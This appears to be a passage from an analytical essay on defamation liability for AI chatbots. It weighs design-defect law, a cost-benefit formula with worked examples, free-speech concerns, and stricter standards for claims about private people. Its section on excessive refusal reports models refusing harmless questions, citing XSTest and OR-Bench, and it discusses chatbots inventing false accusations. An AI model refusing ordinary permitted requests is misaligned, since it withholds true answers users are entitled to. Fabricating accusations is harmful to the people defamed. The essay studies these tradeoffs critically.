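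The figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing. In late 2025, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, the same as two earlier Gemini models. About a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. Artificial Analysis revised the test in between, so the comparison is rough, but the revision is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### When leaving out a safeguard makes a design defective

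In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that defamation law can deal with AI companies without new statutes. He says a company is liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if it learned of the statement and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct the error. Courts have long held companies responsible for mistakes that no person meant to make. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone directory printed an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear."

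As in the design claims against xAI, a plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The court considers the alternative's expense and other drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. Some states also let plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test may not suit chatbots well, because companies constantly warn consumers to expect errors.

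A competitor's lower guessing rate would help a plaintiff show that an alternative design existed. Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he could not show what a careful company would have done differently, whereas a plaintiff suing over an answer from late 2026 could point to Gemini 4 Argon. The company could reply that a model that declines more may also give fewer correct answers. The plaintiff would also have to show that the alternative would have prevented this particular falsehood, and results from a test of general knowledge wouldn't prove that. And courts judge a design by what was available at the time, so a model from 2026 is no evidence against one from 2023.

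Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do the same task. For answers about people's pasts, the comparison might include journalists, background-check firms, neighbors and other chatbots. The result would depend heavily on which of these a court counted, because a chatbot might easily be more accurate than the neighbors but much less accurate than a newspaper.

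### Weighing lost answers against prevented harm

The design test and the negligence test both involve comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Under his formula, a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

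B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The barge's owner should have had somebody on board during working hours, because that cost little compared with the risk. For a chatbot, most of the burden falls on users, who lose true answers.

In the earlier example, a chatbot gives a million answers about named people, and 1,000 of them are defamatory. Suppose the developer trains the model to decline more often, which prevents 800 of the 1,000 false statements but withholds 50,000 true answers. If users share one falsehood in 500, the change prevents 1.6 shared falsehoods (800 ÷ 500), so it withholds about 31,000 true answers for each one prevented (50,000 ÷ 1.6).

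Whether the change is worth making depends on the value of the lost answers. If a shared falsehood does $10,000 of damage on average, the change prevents $16,000 of harm from sharing, which justifies it only if the average lost answer is worth less than 32 cents. A user who can find the same fact elsewhere in a minute may lose about that much. If every shared falsehood cost its victim $100,000, like the one about the builder, the break-even value would be $3.20, and the case for declining to answer would be much stronger. But many posts probably do little damage. The dealer's screenshot about Starbuck had drawn only about 600 views by the time Starbuck sued.

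Changing the other assumptions can also reverse the result. The table keeps the average damage at $10,000.

| Assumption | Shared falsehoods avoided | True answers lost | True answers lost per shared falsehood avoided | Break-even value of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | 50,000 | 31,250 | $0.32 |
| Users share one falsehood in 50 | 16 | 50,000 | 3,125 | $3.20 |
| The model searches before declining and recovers 40,000 of the true answers | 1.6 | 10,000 | 6,250 | $1.60 |
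| The model declines only unsupported accusations, which prevents 400 falsehoods | 0.8 | 2,000 | 2,500 | $4.00 |
| Users publish every answer, as with drafts of public posts | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | $160.00 |

The last row supports a much stricter standard for text that a user plainly means to publish. If someone asks for a public post about the dentist's past, the developer has good reason to make the model verify any accusation first, even if the model would answer a casual question more freely. Users could evade this rule by asking privately and writing the post themselves, but the check would still help people who believe the accusation, since they have no reason to evade it.

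These calculations also leave out the harm that falsehoods do without being shared. If each of the 800 falsehoods did an average of $50 of damage through its first reader, that would add $40,000. This is two and a half times the harm from sharing, so sharing would not be the main reason to reduce errors. The break-even value in the original example would rise from 32 cents to $1.12.

A few answers can also be far more valuable than the average. Most of the 50,000 might be facts like a dentist's opening hours, but a family might learn from one that the babysitter they were about to hire was convicted of child abuse. A developer should therefore consider which answers a safeguard would withhold as well as how many.

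### Free speech and excessive refusal

A company that can be sued for false answers but not for withholding true ones has a financial reason to withhold too much, which worries civil liberties groups. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) argues that broad liability would lead developers to close off whole subjects. Nobody can check everything a chatbot writes the way a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, so developers would have to use broad restrictions.

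Tone relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide that described a poisonous species as safe. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges feared that liability would discourage people from writing about topics that might lead to injury, such as beekeeping. Tone argues that courts should treat general information from chatbots the same way, because adults can weigh what they read and decide whether to act on it.

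That argument is much weaker for defamation. Unlike the foragers, who chose to trust the book, the dentist never chose to trust the chatbot, and she can't protect herself by disbelieving it. Defamation law's fault requirements also already leave room for honest mistakes. And the publisher in *Winter* hadn't written or edited the guide, whereas an AI company's model composes the answer.

Tone's concern about blunt tools is harder to dismiss because developers have already used them. For XSTest, published in 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues asked models 250 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, compared with about 6% for GPT-4. In OR-Bench, a larger test from the next year, models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones.

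Both tests used models that are several generations old, and neither measured refusals to answer questions about named people. OpenAI reported that safe completion made GPT-5's answers both safer and more helpful than an earlier model's, which suggests that better training can reduce the conflict. But refusal rates on dangerous topics are weak evidence of how many true facts a model would withhold if its developer trained it to avoid unsupported accusations. A developer could measure this by asking the model about people with well-documented convictions and about people with none.

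Developers have other reasons to avoid broad refusals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, committed the company to "intellectual freedom," and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quoted OpenAI's view that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Refusing to discuss any politician's criminal record, for example, would help the politicians who have one. According to Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Anthropic fears that training Claude always to recommend professional help could teach it to value box-ticking over helping people. If that is right, a rigid rule about accusations could also make a model evasive on unrelated subjects.

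These objections are strongest against refusing topics and blocking names. They are weak against checking an accusation before making it, because people can discuss ideas freely without a chatbot inventing criminal convictions. If a company blocks a name as an emergency measure after a complaint, it can limit the damage by setting a date to replace the block with a proper correction.

### Private individuals and harm that cannot be undone

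Stricter limits are easiest to justify on outputs about people with no public role. Models are more likely to be wrong about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that errors are especially likely for facts that appear only once in the training data, as the few facts online about a private person often do. Fewer users have a good reason to ask about private people, so a refusal usually withholds less of value. Private people also have more trouble answering a false accusation. The Supreme Court let private individuals sue for defamation without proving actual malice in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), reasoning that public figures have better access to the media and have usually accepted some risk of being talked about.

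A rule limited to private individuals would not have protected MacIsaac, Starbuck or Keene, who all had some public profile. Software also can't always identify who is private, especially when a musician and a stranger share a last name. A better rule would require a source for any accusation of serious wrongdoing against anyone, and stronger evidence when the person is private. The model might repeat an accusation against a senator based on one reliable news report, but mention a private person's conviction only if an official record or news report matched the name, age and town.

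Irreversible harm is a further reason for caution. If a model wrongly declines to answer, the developer can correct it and the user can ask again. A fake nude image may stay in circulation permanently, so refusing to make one is justified even if only a small share of such images would spread. The harm from false accusations is only sometimes reversible. A builder who loses a contract because of one can recover the lost profit, but money does not repair the harm if somebody attacks a man a chatbot has wrongly called a child abuser.

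Refusals can do irreversible harm too. A woman who asks whether her new partner has a record of violence may be in danger if he does and the model won't tell her. If the model wrongly says yes, an innocent man could lose his relationship and, if she warns her friends, his reputation. If the model can't find a record that clearly matches him, it should tell her so, make clear that this doesn't prove he is safe, and explain how she can search court records herself.
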